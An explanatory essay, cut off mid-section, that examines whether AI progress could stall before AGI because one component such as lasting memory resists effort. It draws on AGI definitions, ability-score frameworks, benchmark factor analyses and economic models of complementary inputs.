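# Could AI progress stall before AGI because part of the problem resists effort?

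## The argument for a stall, premise by premise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Most public debate is about when companies will build it, but some people expect AI to stop short of it. They think general intelligence has several necessary parts, and that one or more of these may hardly improve however hard people work on it, even if the others improve quickly. An AI could then become superb at programming and law without being AGI, and getting even better at programming would not close the gap.

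A few terms have a fixed meaning in what follows. A component is an ability, such as reasoning or long-term learning, that researchers can measure and improve at least partly on its own. Focused effort means people, money and computing power aimed at one component on purpose, as opposed to progress that arrives as a by-product. A component is stuck when sustained, well-funded work on it yields almost nothing, and a stall is a long halt in progress towards AGI that a stuck component causes. The argument then runs:

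1. General intelligence has separable components.
2. AGI requires the components that AI still lacks.
3. On at least one substantial missing component, progress so far is negligible.
4. Progress on that component will stay negligible under focused effort.
5. Faster progress on the other components will not free it.

Therefore AI progress stalls before AGI.

### Why it takes all five

Intelligence may not come in separate parts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds something close to this view about language models. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting the next word of a text requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering it opens the way to everything else, and that these models have no clean boundary between language and reasoning. (People do have one, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still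 do mathematics or play chess.) If he is right, there is no separate part that could get stuck while the rest advances. Progress could still halt, but it would halt for all abilities at once, and the halt would be visible in test scores.

A component can also be separate, missing and stuck without mattering, if there is a way around it. In an example from Second Thoughts' essay *The AI Progress Paradox* (about 2023), GPT-4 earned a top mark in the American advanced-placement biology exam with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of facts, although almost anyone would once have said that this took substantial reasoning. Against this, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) appeals to human psychology, where an extreme deficit in one cognitive domain typically impairs the whole person. That is decent evidence about people, but it only partly applies to machines, since a machine with a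 poor memory can consult a database.

The third premise requires progress on the component to be near zero. If the component improves even slowly every year, it will eventually be solved, and the right forecast is a late date for AGI rather than a stall. The gap must also be "substantial", because a gap that one clever trick could close is a poor basis for predicting a long halt.

A lack of past progress on an ability may only mean that few people worked on it. Once that missing ability becomes the main limit on a company's revenue, the company has good reason to move staff and chips to the problem. The fourth premise therefore needs evidence that deliberate efforts have failed, or a reason to expect that they will. It also needs a time span, because five years of failure is a very different prediction from fifty. People who make the argument often leave the time span out.

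Finally, help might come from outside the part of the problem that resists effort. If AI systems take over much of the research that produces better AI, then gains in programming and experiment design will also improve the search for whatever is missing. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Someone who accepts the first four premises but rejects the last should expect a plateau that ends once AI systems are good enough at research.

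### Stalls, delays, pauses and shortages

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) asked whether the AI of the 1960s was on a continuum, like velocity, where each gain takes more effort as one nears the speed of light, or faced a discontinuity, like a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. From inside the field, the slow progress of the first case can look like the stall of the second for years. But a forecaster can extrapolate a date for reaching the goal only in the first case, because climbing trees will never get the man to the moon.

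A deliberate pause ends when somebody decides to end it. OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety or societal problems before it goes further. A halt like that would be no evidence either way on whether any component resists effort.

Shortages are harder to separate from stalls. The blogger Scott Alexander separates them in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where the possible reasons for a late AGI include a bottleneck on continuous learning that makeshift notes cannot relieve and a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. Only the bottleneck on learning would be a stall. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) uses both kinds of reason in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. As evidence of a shortage, Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement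 learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Scaling it up by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the Earth generates in a year. Bouchard also argues that one component is stuck, because AI cannot learn from video in the way it learns from text, and more data and computing power would not fix this.

A shortage of electricity and an unsolved research problem can overlap. A more efficient way of learning would make most of that electricity unnecessary, so the shortage limits progress only because the research problem is still open. As a rough test, a component is not stuck if far more money, chips and power would get it moving.

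### Which AGI?

Whether AGI requires a given component depends on what one means by AGI, and the definitions in use differ a good deal.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks these down into ten abilities and excludes motor skills, touch and specialised economic know-how. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by work instead, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a stricter economic standard. The system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The broadest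 of these definitions comes from surveys of AI experts and is repeated in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). It requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as plumbing and surgery.

Two components show how much turns on the choice.

| Definition | Manual dexterity | Lasting memory of new experience |
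|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: abilities of a well-educated adult | Irrelevant | Necessary, as one of the ten abilities |
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | Necessary only if physical work makes up half or more of the total | Necessary unless notes and other workarounds suffice for most work |
| Forecasting Research Institute: non-physical occupations | Irrelevant | Necessary if over a tenth of the tasks in even one occupation depend on it |
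| Expert surveys: every task | Necessary | Necessary if any task depends on it |

The argument can go wrong if the definition of AGI changes partway through. For example, someone might cite robot hands as the part that resists progress, which is relevant if AGI must do every task, and then conclude that AI will never match an educated adult's mind. If AGI means doing nearly all cognitive work, robot hands no longer matter but memory still does, although how much memory that work requires is debatable.

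The argument fails if AGI is defined loosely enough. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first machines with a command of language, so on his definition progress can no longer stall before AGI. Aguilera Briones examined a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on human psychology or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without data on how far AI replaces labour.

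The systems have since improved, and by December 2026 they can carry out long stretches of professional work with little supervision. GPT-6 Astra, by then three months old, fills out forms, builds websites, lays out circuit boards and drafts tax returns. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, as 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for its predecessor. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating multi-step workflows. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in the engine of Google's web browser, and helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Fried reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached AGI. Todd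 (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected less progress than occurred.

### From Dreyfus to Bouchard

None of this would in itself have impressed Dreyfus, who always disputed the inference that progress meant the goal was near. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation covered game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, dramatic early success had given way to diminishing returns, while pattern recognition had been hard from the start. Translation had received the most money. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it over ten years, and had mainly learned more about how complicated language is. Yet leading researchers defined progress as movement towards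 the ultimate goal. Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon.

Dreyfus also named the missing components, three things he thought people can do and digital computers could not. People take in things at the edge of attention, as when a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece. They tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. They also tolerate ambiguity, using context to settle what a sentence means. Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near".

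The field's reply was scornful. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) ridiculed the idea that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

Dreyfus's forecast has held up badly over the past sixty years. Chess turned out not to need the human knack, so that component was real but unnecessary. Dreyfus placed translation among the tasks wholly out of reach of digital computers, but neural networks that learn from data now translate on digital computers. Only one method, the hand-written program, had been stuck. Dreyfus partly allowed for this, ending the paper by observing that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and worked at the level of the atomic nucleus. Anyone who asserts the fourth premise today faces the same question of whether the component is stuck for everyone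 or only for those who keep using the current method.

Dreyfus later adopted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's name for the mistake, the "first-step fallacy", and traced its history in 2012. Mitchell (2021) quotes the definition in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The fallacy is to believe that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" since their earliest programs, and so to count every improvement, however small, as progress. The warning is sound, but it only removes one reason for optimism. It doesn't show that anything blocks progress towards AGI, whether by current methods or by others.

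Bouchard supplies the obstacles. In November 2025 Bouchard listed six unsolved research problems on the way to AGI:

- hierarchical planning, or breaking a task into subtasks nested inside one another
- continual learning, which goes on after training has finished
- learning from video
- data efficiency, or learning from a handful of examples
- generalisation to situations that the training data hardly covered
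- reliability

Bouchard argues that language models have made no progress on any of these problems. The evidence on data efficiency includes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. By Bouchard's deliberately exaggerated estimate, a human professional needs at most 23 years. Bouchard also denies that AI can overcome these problems by doing AI research, because research changes constantly and a system that cannot adapt from little data cannot do it. Bouchard therefore puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

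That comes close to the full argument, except at the fourth premise. Bouchard grants that every problem will eventually be solved, barring catastrophe, and says nobody knows when video will be. Someone can be this unsure about each problem and still be sure about the date if the problems are independent. If each of the six has a 30 per cent chance of being solved by 2032, the chance that all six will be is about 0.07 per cent. But the problems are probably not independent. An advance in generalisation would very likely improve data efficiency and reliability too, and if one breakthrough solved all six, the chance would be 30 per cent.

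The claim of no progress also looks outdated. Bouchard wrote that no language model had yet produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific field, but the prime-number result is one. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence. This test puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game-like environment with no instructions, and the agent has to discover the rules and the aim. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and took fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that these environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Even so, the score would be hard to explain if there had been no progress on generalisation or on learning from few examples after training. Training itself still requires as much data as Bouchard says.

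Astra scored 99.9 per cent only in a custom set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard rules, which erase that reasoning after every move, the same model scored 62.7 per cent. Such a large gap from memory alone suggests that continual learning is the strongest candidate on Bouchard's list for a stuck component, although keeping notes within a game is far less than permanent learning.

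## Whether general intelligence divides into separate components

Memory alone could delay AGI only if it can stay where it is while other abilities improve. Psychologists have long divided human intelligence into parts, and AI researchers have adapted those divisions to machines. The main evidence against separate components is that AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on almost every other, as if a single ability lay behind them all.

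### Ten abilities from human psychology

Most major intelligence tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test scores go together. If people who are good at one kind of logic puzzle tend to be good at other kinds too, but their vocabularies vary more independently, then reasoning and vocabulary are probably separate abilities. Many such comparisons produced a hierarchy with three levels. General intelligence, which psychologists call g, is at the top. Broad abilities such as reasoning, acquired knowledge and visual processing are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones, such as scanning a picture for a detail, are at the bottom. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that the broad abilities look rather like the subfields of AI research. But researchers can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from how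 people or machines do on tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult, and they used CHC to build a score for it. A standard list of CHC's broad abilities has 16 entries. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six that are physical or sensory and made ten AI abilities from the rest. Each of the ten counts for 10 per cent of the score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

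They then divided each ability's ten points among narrower skills. Reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. For each skill they describe tasks, many from tests that psychologists give to people. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and arrive at their own total, but there is no fixed set of questions, so a score is partly a matter of judgement.

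Their own scores for two OpenAI models, each out of ten, were as follows.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems that habit and learned methods do not cover | 0 | 7 |
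| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind, as text, sound or images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
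| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total (per cent) | | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved between the two models. Of the other three, only memory storage scored zero both times. GPT-5 got no points on the memory storage tasks, which are easy for people, such as recalling the ending of a draft novel read the day before, recalling an address mentioned that morning, or sticking to a user's preference without a reminder.

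That is decent evidence for the first premise. If one underlying ability drove everything, memory storage should have risen at least a little while mathematics went from four to ten and reasoning from zero to seven. (A zero on these tests need not mean that research on memory has got nowhere.)

Aguilera Briones stresses another advantage of using a theory from psychology. Psychologists settled the list of abilities before anyone applied it to AI, so a company cannot quietly drop an ability because its model lacks it. However, Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tests and the weights with AI in mind. They concede that other weights would be reasonable and that a total score can mislead. A model that scored zero for memory storage could still total 90 per cent despite having a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

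### Ten abilities are not ten problems

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of a full score. Of these, 16 were for vision, hearing, and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. A better way of handling images and sound would therefore raise three of the ten scores, and perhaps more. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that most of the remaining gap in reasoning is really a gap in vision. Their evidence includes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out which pattern is missing from a grid. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text. In another set of visual puzzles, merely enlarging the pictures made models do much worse, although the logic was the same.

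So the framework probably overstates how many separate problems there are. Memory storage looks more like a separate problem than the other abilities do, because improvements in vision, hearing or reasoning would not obviously help a model to remember last week. Khoja and Hiscott also singled out memory storage. They expected ordinary engineering to close every other gap, but thought this one needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja estimated a one-in-two chance that a model would score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028. The other nine abilities are worth 90 points in total, so such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage.

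The scores are also old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2025 figures. A 2026 model would almost certainly get a higher total. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means inferring unstated rules from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra did something very close to that in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

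The zero for adaptation may have been harsh even for 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this skill with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for matching cards changes without warning. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave versions of three psychological tests to ten models of roughly GPT-5's generation. More of the models reached the human range on card sorting than on either of the other tests. The models could see the full history of their moves, which makes the test easier. Still, a zero in this scheme can depend a good deal on who does the testing and how.

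### Google DeepMind's ten

A second breakdown, from Google DeepMind, also has ten entries, but they are not the same ten. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
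- executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the eight together.

This framework has no entry for mathematics or reading, which make up a fifth of the score in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. It also omits speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. It does have entries for metacognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, and for social skills, which they spread over several abilities. Two careful groups started from the same science and drew different boundaries, which suggests that the boundaries are partly a matter of choice.

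The two frameworks also divide memory differently. Burnell and colleagues count failing to take in a new fact as a failure of learning and losing it later as a failure of memory, while the other framework includes both under memory storage. Learning may divide further. In people, learning a skill by practice can work independently of learning facts, so "continual learning" could be several problems with different solutions.

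DeepMind's group proposes to test AI systems on private tasks that target each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report how each system ranks among them. A system might be in the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 10th for learning, and the results would not be combined into a total that hides the difference. So far the group has illustrated this only with three invented systems, so it has no real scores to compare with the 27 and 57 per cent.

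They describe the faculties as interacting and overlapping, and present the list of ten as a practical starting point for evaluation. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some things most people can do, but admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects real work.

### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. AI models show the same pattern, and researchers measure it in much the same way.

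The analyst starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test of AI). To put the columns on a common scale, the analyst subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation. The analyst then finds one weight for each benchmark, choosing weights whose squares add up to one and that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model. This weighted sum is the first principal component. If all its weights are positive and it accounts for much of the variation, it is a general factor.

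How much it accounts for depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. In the simple case where every pair of K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, that comes to 73 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the benchmarks were uncorrelated.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt to put AI on a single scale. It combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. It gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark an S-shaped curve that relates this number to the expected score. The curve for a hard benchmark starts to rise only at high capability, and the curve for a benchmark that saturates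 quickly is steep.

The index assumes a general factor, so it is evidence for one only if it fits the data well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that, when the index had 39 benchmarks, one number per model predicted the actual scores very well. In a separate principal component analysis of the same data, the first component explained about half of the variation. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights of similar size, although they ranged from graduate-level science questions to computer-aided design.

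Another result from Epoch AI is harder to reconcile with the first premise. It compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. If the categories corresponded to separate abilities, the correlation between categories would probably be much lower.

Other studies found even stronger factors. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, g usually explains 40 to 60 per cent. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because they depend on the choice of tests and how much the test-takers vary, but by either figure AI looks at least as unified as human intelligence.

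Part of this comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything, and Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering long periods show higher correlations for this reason. To correct for it, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and looked only at how far each model was above or below the trend. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date is usually also unusually good at coding, and the general factor is not just a result of models improving over time.

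Krakauer also argues that the factor is breaking up. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when companies began to specialise in reasoning. This drop would support the first premise, but the second figure comes from only four models. With so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and it will often explain much more. The trend might be real, but this is very weak evidence for it.

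### What a general factor cannot show

If Epoch added a test of remembering conversations from the previous week and every model scored zero, the analyst would have to leave the test out. Its scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with scores on other tests, and standardizing them would mean dividing by zero. The general factor would look exactly as strong as before. Even if that factor explains a high share of the variance, this is not evidence against a component on which every model fails completely, which is the kind that matters most here.

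In practice, such a column rarely gets into the table. A benchmark on which all models score zero year after year is of little use for comparing them, and companies prefer to report tests on which they have improved. Krakauer notes that AI companies train with known benchmarks in mind, which creates a feedback loop that human intelligence tests do not have. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related complaint that the models partly shape the choice of benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues looked for existing tests of their ten faculties and found large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. The general factor describes the abilities that researchers have measured, which mostly do not include lasting learning.

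There is also a bias in the other direction. Epoch suspects that benchmarks get attention when they make the best models look bad. Anyone looking for odd tests that strong models fail will find plenty, and it would be a mistake to treat each failure as a separate missing ability.

Even for the abilities that benchmarks do cover, Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, so developers who raise it improve the model at every task. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. The table of scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

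The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Cases like this support Agüera y Arcas's view that intelligence is a single whole.

Epoch found what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, its analysis identified a second component of borderline statistical significance. This component had positive weights for tests of operating a computer and completing multi-step jobs, and negative weights for tests of understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had focused on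 coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to spend if every improvement carried over to everything else.

Researchers could test whether general intelligence divides into separate components by choosing an unusual task that no developer had trained for and checking whether the strongest models were still the best at it. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what was in the training data.

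In a deep world, a missing ability should improve as models get better in general, unless it needs something that general ability does not provide. In a contingent world, it does not improve until somebody works on it, which is what the first premise of the argument for a stall requires.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Human intelligence has both a general factor, g, and separable parts, and CHC places g above the broad abilities. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of test scores from g as a real thing in the mind that causes them, and psychologists still disagree about whether g exists in the second sense. On one long-standing view, test scores correlate because each test draws on many small mental processes, and different tests share some of them. This would produce a strong general factor without any general ability.

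A list of abilities taken from human test-takers can also leave things out, because factor analysis finds only abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult can return to a job in the morning without having it explained again, so a test of this would hardly distinguish one adult from another, and psychologists would have little reason to include it. A benchmark on which every model scores zero likewise doesn't distinguish one model from another. An ability that all people have and no machine has might therefore be missing from both the psychologists' list and the benchmark tables.

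Conversely, a test that isolates one ability in people can measure a different one in machines. Haznitrama and colleagues found this with Raven's matrices. In earlier research, people got about 81 per cent of the picture version right, while nine volunteers got only 43 or 44 per cent of a text version right. The models did better on text than on pictures. The researchers' second test involves searching a set of boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly rechecking any box. People do this almost perfectly when they can see a record of their moves, so memory is what limits them. The models had such a record throughout, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with images. Adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained no new information. The test had therefore mostly measured how well GPT-5 reads pictures, not its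 memory.

The models' scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices were also almost unrelated to their average on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. If that result held up, it would be a good example of an ability outside the general factor. But it comes from at most ten models, so the true correlation could easily be 0.5.

The mismatch between models and people may be shrinking. Eight of the ten models had a different pattern of difficulty from the human volunteers, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest, had roughly the same one. DeepMind's group still thinks some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and notes that AI already has abilities that people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it.

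It is therefore safer to rely on divisions that appear in the machines' own behavior. With memory, for example, the human categories would have been misleading. The list of 16 broad abilities counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. GPT-5 could retrieve an enormous amount from its training but stored nothing from a conversation once the session was over, because its developers had fixed its internal settings when training ended.

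## How one missing component can hold back the whole

An AI that stores no lasting memories lacks something people have, but it might not need them to qualify as AGI. The second premise of the argument for a stall is that AGI requires the components AI still lacks. Whether that is true depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Economists have long studied the same question about workers, machines and materials.

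### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if production needs both, so that more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, as with gas and electric heaters. A single formula, the constant-elasticity production function, covers both cases and everything in between:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

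Here Y is output, each x is the quantity of one input, and each a is that input's weight, with the weights adding up to one. The number ρ, which is at most one, sets how easily the inputs replace one another. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Inputs are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

Suppose there are two equally weighted inputs and σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. The formula becomes

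Y = 2 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂).

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. If the first stays at 1 while the second grows to 3, 9 and 99, output rises to 1.5, 1.8 and 1.98, but it never passes 2, however large the second input gets. If the first input falls to 0, output is 0 whatever the second input is.

Other elasticities give very different results. In this table the first input is stuck, at either 1 or 0.

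| Elasticity (σ) | Stuck at 1, other input at 100 | Stuck at 1, other input unlimited | Stuck at 0, other input at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited | 25 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | Unlimited | 50 |

Even when components are complements, one stuck at a low level only puts a ceiling on output, unless that level is zero, in which case output is zero too. The ceiling depends on the component's weight. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it equals the stuck component's level divided by its weight, so if one of ten equally weighted components were stuck at 1, output could still rise from 1 to nearly 10 as the others improved. Anyone who predicts a stall because some ability is weak, but not absent, has to explain why the ceiling lies below AGI.

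Once the other inputs are plentiful, nearly all further gains come from increasing the one that has lagged. For example, if output is the harmonic mean of two inputs, 1 and 99, doubling the 99 adds 0.01 to output, while doubling the 1 adds 1.94.

### One zero among ten abilities

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* puts the ten ability scores of Hendrycks and colleagues into this formula with equal weights. Setting ρ to 1 gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, which treats the abilities as perfect substitutes. Setting ρ to 0 gives the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Setting ρ to −1 gives the harmonic mean, used in the two-input example. For an AI that scores 100 per cent on nine abilities, the result depends on the tenth as follows.

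| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

The same AI can therefore count as 90% of the way to AGI or 0%, depending only on ρ. Under the two stricter means, the first few points gained on the missing ability raise the overall score far more than later points do.

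For GPT-5, which scored zero on storing memories, the paper reports an arithmetic mean of 58 per cent, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. (The arithmetic mean is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues published.) The geometric mean should also be 0, because multiplying by zero gives zero, but the paper replaces zeros with one millionth. A floor of one trillionth would have given about 4, so the reported 16 is not very informative. The effect of improving memory storage is more informative. If that score rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 54.

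Nobody has measured which value of ρ is right for minds. The paper averages over all values from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. It supports this choice by noting that the figures are close to GPT-5's score on one hard reasoning test (10 or 18 per cent, depending on the version) and GPT-4's on another (about 6 per cent). Two models and two tests are very weak evidence, and a different pair of tests could have matched a different mean.

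GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are perhaps a better guide. The model lost over a third of its score when the rules erased its reasoning after every move. It should have lost almost all of its score if memory and reasoning were strict complements on that test, and hardly any if they were perfect substitutes. They were therefore somewhere between the two, at least for short games in which the model could still see the current position.

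Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100 per cent. The choice of mean does not affect whether a system meets that standard, because all of these means reach 100 only when every ability does. The second premise is therefore true by their definition, and would be true even if memory storage turned out to have no practical use.

### Slow parts and stuck parts

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl applied similar reasoning to time. If a computer speeds up a fraction p of a job by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

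1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work a thousand times faster. The project then takes just over 10 days, which is about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster, because the other 10 days remain. Amdahl's law, which gives these speed-ups, is the production function with an elasticity of 0.5, where each part's weight is its share of the original time. The ceiling of 2 in the earlier example is the speed-up from doing half a job instantly.

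Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a job still gets done at its old speed, so that part only delays the job. If nobody can do that part at all, the job stalls and is never finished, however fast the other parts become. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as an example of a delay. They have taken more than 20 years since a robot race in 2005, and for most of that time an observer could have mistaken slow progress for none.

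Whether a part is slow or stuck also depends on who is allowed to do it. In a business, a task that AI cannot do is usually only slow, because a person can do it instead. The same task counts as stuck for AGI, because the machine has to do it without human help.

Michael Kremer's O-ring model, from 1993, is about quality instead of speed. Its name comes from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's value that survives that task, and total output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

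Y ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If the value of a project depends on multiplying the quality of its ten tasks, doing every task at 0.99 preserves about 90 per cent of the value, while doing nine perfectly and one at 0.5 preserves half. Because no task can be done better than perfectly, excellent work on nine tasks cannot make up for poor work on the tenth.

The O-ring model also implies that improving a weak task raises output more as the other tasks improve. Raising one task's quality from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 512 times as much to output when the other nine are perfect as when they are all at 0.5. If abilities combine like this, every advance in coding or mathematics increases the benefit of solving whatever is still missing. That is a reason to expect people to focus on the missing component, but they may still fail to solve it.

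People who do the remaining tasks can also get better at them. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others, so automating one task changes the return to automating the next. A human weak link can therefore improve as AI spreads. An AI with a stuck component doesn't improve this way, because extra time doesn't help with a task it cannot do at all.

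### Jones and Tonetti's growth model

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the mathematics of complements to the American economy. In its model, output requires a fixed set of tasks, which are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms automate a task when a machine's cost falls to that of a worker. The switch saves nothing at first, but the task then benefits from machines' faster improvement.

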